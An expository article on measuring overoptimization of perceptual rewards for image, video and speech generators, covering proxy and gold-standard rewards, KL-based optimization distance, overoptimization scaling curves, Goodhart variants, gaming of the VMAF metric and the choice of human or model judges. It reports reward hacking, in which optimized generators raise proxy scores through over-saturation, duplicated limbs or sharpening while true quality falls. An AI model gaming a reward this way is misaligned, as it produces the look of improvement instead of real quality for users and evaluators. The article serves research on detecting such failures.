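# Setting the gold standard when measuring overoptimization of perceptual rewards

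## Rewards for images and sound, and what overoptimization means

A perceptual reward is a score for how good an image, video or sound seems to a person. Developers use it as a target when they train a generator or choose among its outputs. People can supply these scores themselves, as they long have in speech research, where a panel listens to clips and rates each one, usually from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the mean opinion score (MOS). But panels are slow and expensive, and training a generator takes a great many scores, so developers usually train a second model to predict the panel's ratings and then train the generator to score well on those predictions.

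PickScore is a typical perceptual reward for images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the web app that collected its training data. Anyone could type a prompt, look at two generated images and pick the better one or call a tie. A new image then replaced the loser and the user chose again. The researchers started from CLIP, a model that turns a text and an image into two lists of numbers that match closely when the text fits the image. They trained it further on a version of the data with 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. An image's score measures how closely its numbers match those of its prompt. If two images have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a user prefers the first is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two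 scores, so a single PickScore has no natural zero and no unit.

The counterpart for speech is a MOS predictor, such as *UTMOS* (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022), which was built for a competition among such predictors. Its main training set held 4,974 clips from 175 speech systems, with 39,792 ratings by 288 listeners, or eight per clip. A network pretrained on unlabelled speech processes the raw waveform, further layers score each short frame, and the prediction is the average of those scores. Because listeners use the five-point scale differently, the network also receives the identity of the listener and of the listening test during training. In use, it receives an invented "mean listener" instead. On the competition's test clips, the full system's ranking of speech systems had a correlation of 0.936 with the ranking from human ratings.

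*How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) describes MOS predictors as the standard tool for evaluating generated speech and, increasingly, the reward for training speech generators. The same predictor can therefore be used both to train a generator and to evaluate its output.

### Ways to raise the score

The simplest method, best-of-n selection, leaves the generator unchanged. It draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. It suits diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, because each starting noise gives a different picture. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) treats this selection as a search over starting noises. Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select among images made by varying the noise and adding stock phrases of praise to the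 prompt. Raters preferred the selected images to the generator's ordinary ones 71.4% of the time.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights. If the reward model is differentiable, developers can compute how the score responds to small changes in the output, then backpropagate that gradient through the generator to update its weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes this method for images. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses it for speech, with gradients from a set of reward models including a MOS predictor.

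Reinforcement learning doesn't need the reward model's gradient. The generator produces a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used UTMOS as the reward model and raised its score from 2.90 to 3.65. The score from a separate MOS predictor, NISQA, also rose, from 3.74 to 4.02, and listeners preferred the tuned speech in 67% of comparisons.

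Optimizing a perceptual reward can also change the output in unexpected ways. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the researchers maximized a predicted aesthetic score, and their generator stopped making naturalistic images and made artistic drawings instead. Whether that is a loss depends on which style the user wanted. Other effects are more clearly defects. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the effects of optimizing PickScore or the similar preference model HPS. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained a generator on HPS and got vivid, over-saturated pictures. They also found duplicated limbs under every reward they tried. For speech, *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) warns that optimizing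 the predictor DNSMOS alone may raise DNSMOS while damaging other qualities, so it adds UTMOS and a check on the words to the reward.

The proxy reward is the score that the optimization directly raises. The gold standard is whatever a study treats as true quality when it checks the proxy, such as the judgments of a panel of people or the scores of another model. A model used this way is a judge model, which the language-model literature calls a gold reward model. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stagnates or falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for the harmful part of this stage in images, where scores rise but people judge the pictures to be worse. Without a gold standard, researchers can't detect overoptimization because they see only the rising proxy reward.

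### Measuring how hard one has pushed

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The saying works as a warning, but it doesn't specify how much pressure is too much, which can't be answered without a unit of pressure.

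The usual unit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized generator π and its starting point π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. The divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, taken over the outputs that the optimized generator now produces. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero for an unchanged generator. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI blog post, gives a special case in which the optimization amounts to discarding every output outside some subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability, so keeping only the top 1% of outputs gives a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats.

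Best-of-n is a softer version of the same cut, and its divergence has a formula. Rank every possible output by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary draw lands anywhere on the scale with equal density. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives

D = log n − (n − 1)/n

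Optimization distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence. The root is there because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small moves away from the start, so moving twice as far quadruples it.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching a large divergence through best-of-n takes a very large number of samples. With reinforcement learning, OpenAI had typically reached about 10 nats on tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

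Estimates of d can be too high, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-n gives an upper bound. If a generator has only two possible outputs, equally likely, its divergence from the starting point never exceeds log 2, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when the n samples rarely include duplicates, as is normal for images generated from random noise. The divergence is harder to calculate for reinforcement learning on a diffusion model, because the probability of a finished image or clip has no simple expression. One of the methods that Chen and colleagues compare adds up the divergence at each denoising step instead. That sum is never smaller than the divergence between the finished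 outputs, so it can overstate d but not understate it.

### The curve that rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of text models, fitted curves showing how true quality changes as a language model is optimized against a proxy reward. This required measuring small differences in quality at many distances from the starting model, and human labels in that quantity are expensive. The researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained earlier on real human preferences, and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. The answer with the higher score was always marked as preferred, so the labels had no noise. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language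 model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, flattened and fell, and a different formula fitted it for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting generator at 0. For best-of-n, α is the initial gain per unit of distance d, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. The slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice the peak distance, the score is back to 0. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak then comes at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes a best-of-n of about 150. Losing the entire gain would take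 about 24 million samples. Someone who picks the best of 16 pictures would stop before the peak and might wrongly conclude that the score never falls.

For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tried versions without that defect, but these extrapolated worse. The best-of-n formula is better supported. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the new results matched its predictions.

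Larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning a gentler decline. More training data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. The achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the divergence until the divergence exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, after which further divergence brings no more improvement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar decay at high divergence for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

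Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and for the same damage. Equal d therefore does not mean equal optimization across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt are noisy. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

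### A noisy proxy and a broken one

Noise alone, of the ordinary kind, does not make the curve turn down. Take a proxy that equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Whoever selects for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the expected quality at proxy score s is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a two-point gain in the proxy brings a one-point gain in quality. Quality still rises with every gain in the proxy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification calls this regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes it with the example of a basketball team picked on height alone, where tall players are better on average but the tallest is seldom the best.

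Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. A proxy learns its rule from a limited range of examples, and optimization pushes outputs outside that range, where the rule may no longer hold. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the generator keeps lengthening its answers long after that has stopped helping. Colour is a plausible equivalent for images, given Hong and colleagues' results with HPS. UTMOS was trained on speech from systems in past competitions, and its training set included no listener ratings of a generator that had been optimized against UTMOS for thousands of updates. In the fitted curves, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart.

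Whether optimizing a proxy reward also improves true quality depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, loosening the limit on divergence lets true quality rise without bound. When the error is heavy-tailed, a generator can reach any proxy score and be no better than it was at the start, because a few outputs with extreme errors supply all the reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality and, among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower quality. Kwa and colleagues sampled from two open reward models for language and found mostly light tails, but they doubted that real errors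 are independent of quality, which their light-tailed result requires.

Optimizing further against a noisy proxy is inefficient but still helps a little, whereas optimizing further against a proxy outside the range where it is reliable does harm. In the second case, the right response is to stop at an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the generator). Distinguishing the two cases requires the gold standard, and is hard near the peak, where a slow rise in the gold-standard score looks much like a slow fall.

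### What the labels leave out

Gao and colleagues treat their gold standard as correct by definition, which they name as the main limitation of their work. Their curves measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. A labeller may choose an option that only appears to do the job, as happened when a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

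The riddle shows the second mismatch. The gold model gave the pothole sentence a higher score than "A sponge", which is the riddle's answer, so we can tell that the gold model is wrong. We can check much of what language models do in this way, against a correct sum or a known fact. Hong and colleagues point out that rewards for pictures mostly lack such a check and are imperfect stand-ins for human preference. If a judge model scores the more saturated of two sunset pictures higher, there is no correct answer to check that score against.

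Human judgments can also differ from what the user wanted, depending on who the judges are and what they know. When Kirstain and colleagues had human annotators (friends and colleagues of theirs) predict which image a user had picked, the annotators scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore. The annotators could see the prompt and both images but didn't know what the user had in mind when typing the prompt. A panel of careful strangers also lacks this knowledge, so a study that uses one as its gold standard measures what strangers like, which may be well worth measuring but isn't what the user wanted.

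*Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (2025) argues that even speech lacks a secure gold standard, although everyone knows what a person sounds like and recordings are easy to get. It treats playing back a recording as a form of speech synthesis, and the recording as only a proxy for live speech, which a speaker adjusts from moment to moment to suit the listener.

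## Deciding what the gold standard should measure

If even a recording of a live speaker is only a proxy, researchers have to decide what will count as true quality, because different choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same checkpoint. Suppose a developer trains an image generator on a perceptual reward and gives it the prompt "a red bicycle against a brick wall". Before training, it drew ordinary bicycles and walls. Now it draws a gleaming, deep red bicycle in front of a wall so blurred that it is barely visible, and the picture is much the same every time. Many viewers would prefer the new picture to any of the old ones. But it fits the prompt less well, and a set of eight would have little variety.

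### What a rater can judge in a single output

In compression, noise removal and restoration there is a source, so raters can compare the output with it and rate how noticeable or annoying the change is. This catches over-sharpening, colour shifts and invented detail, even when they are attractive. It doesn't work for a generator that has only a text prompt, and it misleads when the source is poor. *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an enhanced image beats its source. A diffusion-based enhancer made six versions of each of 29,868 image crops, and 240 people compared the versions with the originals. The majority called the new version better in 42.5% of pairs and worse in 42.7%. A gold standard that measures only visible difference would count the improvements as damage.

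Raters can also score an output on its own. In *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (2018), online workers watched a video and then rated it on a sliding scale from Bad to Excellent, judging it against the best possible video of the same content, which they had to imagine. Raters can catch blur, noise and duplicated limbs this way, but they can't tell, for example, that a sharp restored portrait shows a different face or that a clear cloned voice isn't the speaker's. The word "quality" is also ambiguous. *IQA-Adapter* (Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues, 2024) separates technical quality, meaning freedom from distortions such as blur and compression damage, from aesthetic quality, which is more subjective and depends more on the content. Raters who don't know which of the two to score will mix them in unknown proportions.

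In a preference test, the rater sees two outputs and picks one, but the instructions vary. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compared the instructions given to raters for several reward models. Pick-a-Pic's users had to click the image they "personally prefer". Raters for HPS ranked four images on aesthetic appeal, fit to the text and image quality together, while raters for another reward model, ImageReward, ranked images on fit to the text, fidelity and harmlessness.

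A preference test can show directly that people like a tuned generator's output less than the original model's. It doesn't show why, and it can miss a defect if the output also became more appealing. The result also depends on the starting model. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) trained two image-editing models on the reward HPSv2, which gives higher scores to bright, vivid and detailed pictures. BrushNet already made vibrant images, and the training overoptimized it, making its output unnaturally vivid. FLUX.1 Fill had been producing plain images, and the same push towards colour made them more pleasing.

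To measure fit to the prompt, the rater checks whether the output contains what the user asked for: the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, or, for speech, the right words. This detects when a generator has begun to ignore its instructions, but it doesn't cover anything the prompt didn't mention. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained a generator on GenEval, which checks for the objects and arrangements specified in the prompt. The generator produced the correct objects, but the backgrounds became simpler or disappeared. One of the published studies discussed later found that fit can improve while quality falls.

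### Judging a set of outputs

None of these judgements can reveal that a generator has collapsed to one style. The average of single-image ratings depends only on how good each image is, so it goes up if a generator replaces all its outputs with copies of its best one. Preference tests also miss the collapse, because each comparison shows only one picture from each generator. Liang and colleagues report that optimizing preference rewards often makes a generator repeat the same styles, colours and visual templates.

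To see a collapse, the rater needs several outputs at once. Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, start from a designer who looks through a grid of images for ideas. Their metrics add up the relevance of the images in the order in which the designer is likely to view them, and multiply each image's relevance by

1 − (its greatest similarity to any image already seen)

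In a grid of eight identical pictures, the first counts in full and the other seven add nothing to the score. Metrics that discount repeated images this way agreed better with people's preferences between grids. The most common automatic alternative, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones. Arabzadeh and colleagues point out that a generator can match those statistics even if its individual images are poor responses to their prompts.

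People find variety hard to judge unless they know which kind to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, built pairs of image sets with a known intended answer and asked annotators which set was more diverse. With eight images per set, the annotators were right 26.7% of the time, which is about chance. When the question named the attribute, such as the colour of the apples, accuracy rose to 53.3%. When annotators first had to count the attribute's different values in each set, it reached 77.9%. Some of the remaining errors were arguably the researchers' fault. In a set of chairs meant to vary in material, every annotator counted only three or four types, because metal, iron and aluminium look alike.

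A set of images from a single prompt shows whether the generator repeats itself on that prompt, but only a set that mixes prompts can show whether portraits, landscapes and bicycles have all taken on the same golden light. A study of variety also needs a measure of quality, because a varied set can still consist of bad pictures.

### When an edit pleases viewers but departs from the source

Video engineers have had to choose between measuring visible difference and measuring preference. Netflix developed the metric VMAF to predict how viewers will rate a compressed video, on a scale from 0 to 100. It compares the video with its source, computes several features and combines them with a model trained on mean opinion scores. Developers who began optimizing their video for VMAF found that sharpening the video or increasing its contrast raised the score.

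Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, traces the effect to two of the features. One of them, visual information fidelity (VIF), treats each small region of the processed frame as the source multiplied by a gain g, plus some noise. For a single region, it comes to

VIF = log(1 + g²S / (V + N)) / log(1 + S/N)

Here S is the variance of the source in that region, V is the variance of the noise that processing added, and N is the variance of the noise assumed in the viewer's visual system. An untouched region has g = 1 and V = 0, so its VIF is 1. Compression blurs detail and pushes g below 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 makes g = 1.5. With S/N set to 15 for easy arithmetic, VIF rises to log 34.75 / log 16, or 1.28. According to the formula, the edited picture carries more information about the source than the source does. The second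 feature, which measures loss of detail, can exceed 1 in a similar way.

Li's remedy is a variant called "no enhancement gain", or NEG. It replaces any g above 1 with 1 and puts a matching cap on the detail feature. Li scored versions of one frame with both, after switching off the step that normally keeps scores between 0 and 100:

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Source, unedited | 97.4 | 97.4 |
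| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed in a mode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The ranking of the two compressed versions reverses. But on two datasets of ordinary compressed video, the cap did not change VMAF's correlation with human ratings.

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tested a separate question, whether viewers like such edits. They had 114 people compare six videos with edited versions whose VMAF was 46% higher on average. The original won 58.3% of its direct comparisons, so most of the extra score came with no improvement or with harm. But one edit, a tone-mapping method that redistributes light and dark, ranked above the original. A preference test counts that edit as an improvement, even though a test of visible difference counts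 it as damage.

NEG resolves the conflict by giving a processed video no credit for improving on its source. Li recommends it for comparing codecs, the programs that compress video, because an engineer choosing between two codecs wants to know how well each one compresses, without a sharpening filter affecting the result. The rule also protects film-makers. Li told the podcast The VideoVerse that Netflix wants to preserve the creative intent of its professionally made films and shows, including their film grain. The software company Fora Soft reports that Netflix made the rule the default in VMAF v1, released in June 2026. NEG is less useful to a viewer who enjoys a crisper picture, or to someone restoring a bad phone video, who is trying to improve on the source.

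Chen, Wu and colleagues let viewers' judgements settle the question instead. Their metric scores an output y against a source x, with lower scores being better:

D = F + λ·N(y), where λ = exp(k(N(x) − N(y)))

F measures the departure from the source, and N measures how unnatural an image looks. When the source looks much more natural than the output, λ is close to zero and only the departure counts. When the output looks more natural, λ grows and naturalness dominates. Training fits the metric, including the constant k, to people's judgements, so an output can score better than its source if people tend to like such changes. This suits restoration, but a film archive that wants to preserve its grain should prefer the cap.

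Neither choice makes a metric safe to optimize. Siniukov and colleagues raised NEG by up to 23.6% by adjusting brightness and sharpening. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) describes an image that scored 100 on standard VMAF despite looking noticeably poor, because optimization had pushed the image into a range where the metric no longer works.

### What makes a judgement correct

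After choosing a quantity, researchers still need to decide how the raters' answers relate to it. On one view, a fixed procedure defines quality, and whatever the procedure yields is correct. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of this view in 1927, when he argued that a concept such as length means nothing beyond the operations used to measure it. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines photorealism as the extent to which people fail to tell an image from a photograph, which avoids the subjectivity of asking whether it looks realistic. Gao and colleagues' gold model is a more extreme case because it is correct by definition.

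A fixed procedure is easy to repeat and leaves little to argue about, but if it defines what is being measured, there are no grounds for calling its results biased. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The researchers then compared only the two real photographs in each set. Under both instructions, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, and the effect was stronger under the aesthetic wording. Mannering and colleagues call this a bias because they assume that the photographs were of comparable fidelity, which requires an idea of fidelity independent of the ranking. If the ranking procedure defines fidelity, attractiveness is part of fidelity. We also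 couldn't say that a generator has learned to exploit its panel, because whatever the panel rewards is good by definition.

A second view treats each judgement as a noisy measurement of a hidden quantity that is the same for all raters. It comes from psychologists such as Charles Spearman, who treated a test score as a true value plus error, and Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 placed compared items on a hidden scale. Machine-learning researchers mostly follow this view, averaging ratings into a MOS, training UTMOS to predict the ratings of an invented mean listener, or taking a majority vote. If the view is right, errors should cancel as the panel grows, and different groups of people should agree about which output is better.

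People often agree on narrow questions. When Albuquerque and colleagues' annotators compared the variety of image sets on a named attribute, their agreement exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement is harder to get on colour. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020) raised the saturation of 16 paintings by 50–80% and had 147 students rate how much they liked each version, from 0 to 100. Psychology students liked the saturated versions 2.9 points more. Students of art history and design liked them 0.7 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A panel with equal numbers of each would show a gain of about 1.1 points, which describes neither group, and a larger panel would only estimate that average more precisely.

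On the third view, the distribution of judgements is itself the result, and there may be no single right value behind it. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard reference on measurement terms, allows a quantity to have a set of true values when its definition leaves details open. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty similarly treat disagreement among annotators as information when labelling data for machine learning. In quality testing, *Generalised Score Distribution* (2022) models the spread of answers to each item as well as their average, and tests the model on 1,183,696 responses from 33 experiments. The results are evidence that the spread is regular enough to model, but a shared value with errors around it would also produce a spread.

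Janowski, Pinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fix Your Netflix Experiment*, provide stronger evidence that people really differ. Participants chose a film and pressed a button whenever the picture quality disturbed them. Each had their own threshold, and they fell into two groups. The demanding group started pressing at a quality between "good" and "excellent" on the usual five-point scale, and the relaxed group only between "fair" and "good". If optimizing a generator made quality fall steadily through both thresholds, overoptimization would set in earlier for the demanding group.

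However, a developer can't choose which checkpoint to release from a distribution alone. If 60% of viewers slightly prefer the new one and 40% find it ugly, someone has to decide how much weight to give each group. A wide spread can also come from inattentive raters, and distinguishing that from a difference in taste takes repeated judgements and some statistics. For an extra arm or a garbled word, it is reasonable to assume that raters are judging the same quantity, so the average will do. For saturation and style, a study should report the groups separately. Both approaches need a fixed procedure to give repeatable results.

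### Quick choices and longer looks

Human judgement can be a proxy too. Chen, Wu and colleagues' participants took about 3.4 seconds per comparison. A rater working that fast might favour saturated colour, gloss or a handsome face that they would discount after a longer look. If people labelled the proxy's training data this quickly, a generator could learn to produce gloss, and a panel working at the same speed would approve. The panel's scores would then keep rising after scores based on considered judgement had peaked.

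Kamali and colleagues showed 450 generated images and 149 photographs to 50,444 people for different lengths of time, and found that viewing time significantly affected how accurately participants told the two apart. The researchers had selected images that didn't look fake at first glance, and the participants knew they were looking for fakes, so the effect may differ for raters who are choosing a favourite.

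Some evidence suggests that superficial appeal can also outweigh fidelity. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points. The two tests weren't symmetrical, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first and 10 in the second. Participants who took longer over the survey tended to show less of the bias, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

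Other experiments suggest that liking forms quickly and then changes little. In *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) showed 21 people images for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds, or gave them a sweet to suck for the same lengths of time. Participants reported pleasure just as strong after one second as after thirty, and the correlation between duration and felt beauty was only 0.10. The students in Reymond and colleagues' study saw each painting first for a tenth of a second and later for as long as they liked. Overall, the small preference for extra saturation held under both conditions, and viewing time had no significant effect on liking in either group. But neither experiment used images optimized to please, which are the most likely to look better at a glance than on reflection.

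The objection therefore has more support for hidden defects than for taste. More time helps raters find an extra finger or an impossible shadow, but it is less likely to change their minds about saturated colour. It can also be wrong for the image's purpose. People glance at thumbnails, so a considered verdict on one would measure a reaction its viewers never have.

A task can reveal aspects of quality that ratings miss. Kamali and colleagues asked participants to tell generated images from photographs, so a glossy image got no credit for looking nice. Janowski and colleagues gave people a button that let them watch a film of their own choice with little interruption. They designed it to test whether asking people about quality changes how they behave, and most participants tolerated only very high quality. For synthetic speech, a listener could write down the words or follow spoken directions.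 Each task covers only part of quality, though, since speech can be perfectly intelligible and still unpleasant to listen to.

The easiest remedy is to ask separate questions. In Reymond and colleagues' experiment, added saturation barely changed the art students' liking but raised their confusion from 1.80 to 2.05 on a five-point scale, an effect that a single question about liking would have missed. The psychology students' confusion hardly changed. Separate questions don't fully separate the judgements, however, since attractiveness still influenced the people whom Mannering and colleagues asked to judge only fidelity.

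### Writing the specification

A study should write down its gold standard before the optimization begins. Otherwise the researchers can look at several curves and report the one that never turns down. The specification for the bicycle generator might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Which of two images for the same prompt has fewer visible defects; separately, which one the rater prefers; separately, which of two sets of eight images shows more variety in the setting |
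| Population | Adults who use image generators at least once a month and have no training in art or design |
| Conditions | Full-size images on a laptop or desktop screen, with the prompt visible |
| Time | At least ten seconds before answering, with no upper limit |

The entry should give the quantity in the exact words the rater will read, since even changing "aesthetic preference" to "image fidelity/quality" altered the rankings of faces. If there is a source, the entry should specify whether an output can score higher than it. If the quantity concerns a set, the entry should give the set's size and how the researchers draw it, because hand-picked examples would hide a collapse.

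The population of raters should match the people who will use the output, and the specification should name any groups whose results the study will report separately. A panel of art students and a panel of psychology students could disagree about whether a checkpoint with more saturated output is an improvement.

Viewing conditions determine which defects people can see. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard VMAF model assumes a 1920×1080 display viewed from about three times the height of the screen. People typically hold a phone four or five screen heights away, where the same artefacts are less visible. A checkpoint could therefore pass on a phone and fail on a television. Similarly, a speech study needs to specify whether people listen on headphones or loudspeakers, how loud the audio is, and whether there is background noise. The rating procedure and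 the order of the items also affect the answers.

The time limit should depend on how people will use the output and which defects the study is meant to detect. For images, the specification should state how long each one stays on the screen and whether raters can zoom in. For speech, it should state whether raters can replay the clip, because a listener who hears a sentence only once may miss a mispronounced name.

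## Using another model as the gold standard

A specification like the one for the bicycle generator requires a panel of people, which few developers can assemble for every checkpoint. Many studies use a judge model instead, in one of two set-ups. In the synthetic set-up, the judge also labels the data that trains the proxy, so its scores are the true scores by definition. In the held-out set-up, the proxy is an ordinary reward, and the researchers treat the scores of a different reward model, which they did not use in training, as the true quality. The two set-ups produce similar graphs that support different conclusions.

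### What judge models make possible

The main advantage of using a model as the gold standard is that it can make far more judgements than people can. To study best-of-n selection for language models, Aouad and colleagues had a judge model score 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, just over a million answers in all. The image raters in Chen, Wu and colleagues' study took 3.4 seconds per item. Reading an answer takes longer than looking at an image, but even at that pace one person would need about 990 hours to judge each answer once.

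Those scores give the whole best-of-n curve without any further sampling. Sort the N answers to a prompt by proxy reward. The answer in place i, counting from the lowest, is the best of n randomly chosen answers with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the judge's scores with these weights gives the expected quality at that n. The same scores serve for every n up to 8,192 and for every proxy, since a new proxy only changes the sorting.

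A panel can usually rate only a few checkpoints, so it may miss a peak in quality. On the earlier example curve, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality is 0.75 at both d = 1 and d = 3. A panel that rated only those two checkpoints would find no difference, although quality had risen to 1 and fallen back in between.

Judge models are also easier to rerun. A reward model with fixed weights normally gives the same picture the same score every time, so another laboratory can repeat the measurement exactly. A language model that answers a written question is less consistent, and its answer may depend on which option comes first. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by asking their judge about each pair in both orders, eight times per order, and taking the majority answer.

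Even a large commercial model can be cheap to use this way. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* used GPT-4o to inspect images for signs of reward hacking during training, at $0.015 per pass. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples, and two open models reached 87.5% and 84.0%. The detector already had a summary of how images look when each reward begins to fail, so these figures may not carry over to a new kind of failure.

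### When the judge writes the labels

In the synthetic set-up, which Gao and colleagues used for their scaling laws, the judge labels pairs of outputs, the proxy learns from those labels, and the judge then scores the outputs of a generator optimized against the proxy. Aouad and colleagues used it in September 2026 to test their theory of how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Their judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and recorded each proxy's highest judge score on its best-of-n curve.

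In symbols, the theory predicts that the gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The divergence worth spending is therefore about log M, which grows very slowly: ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by just 1.4.

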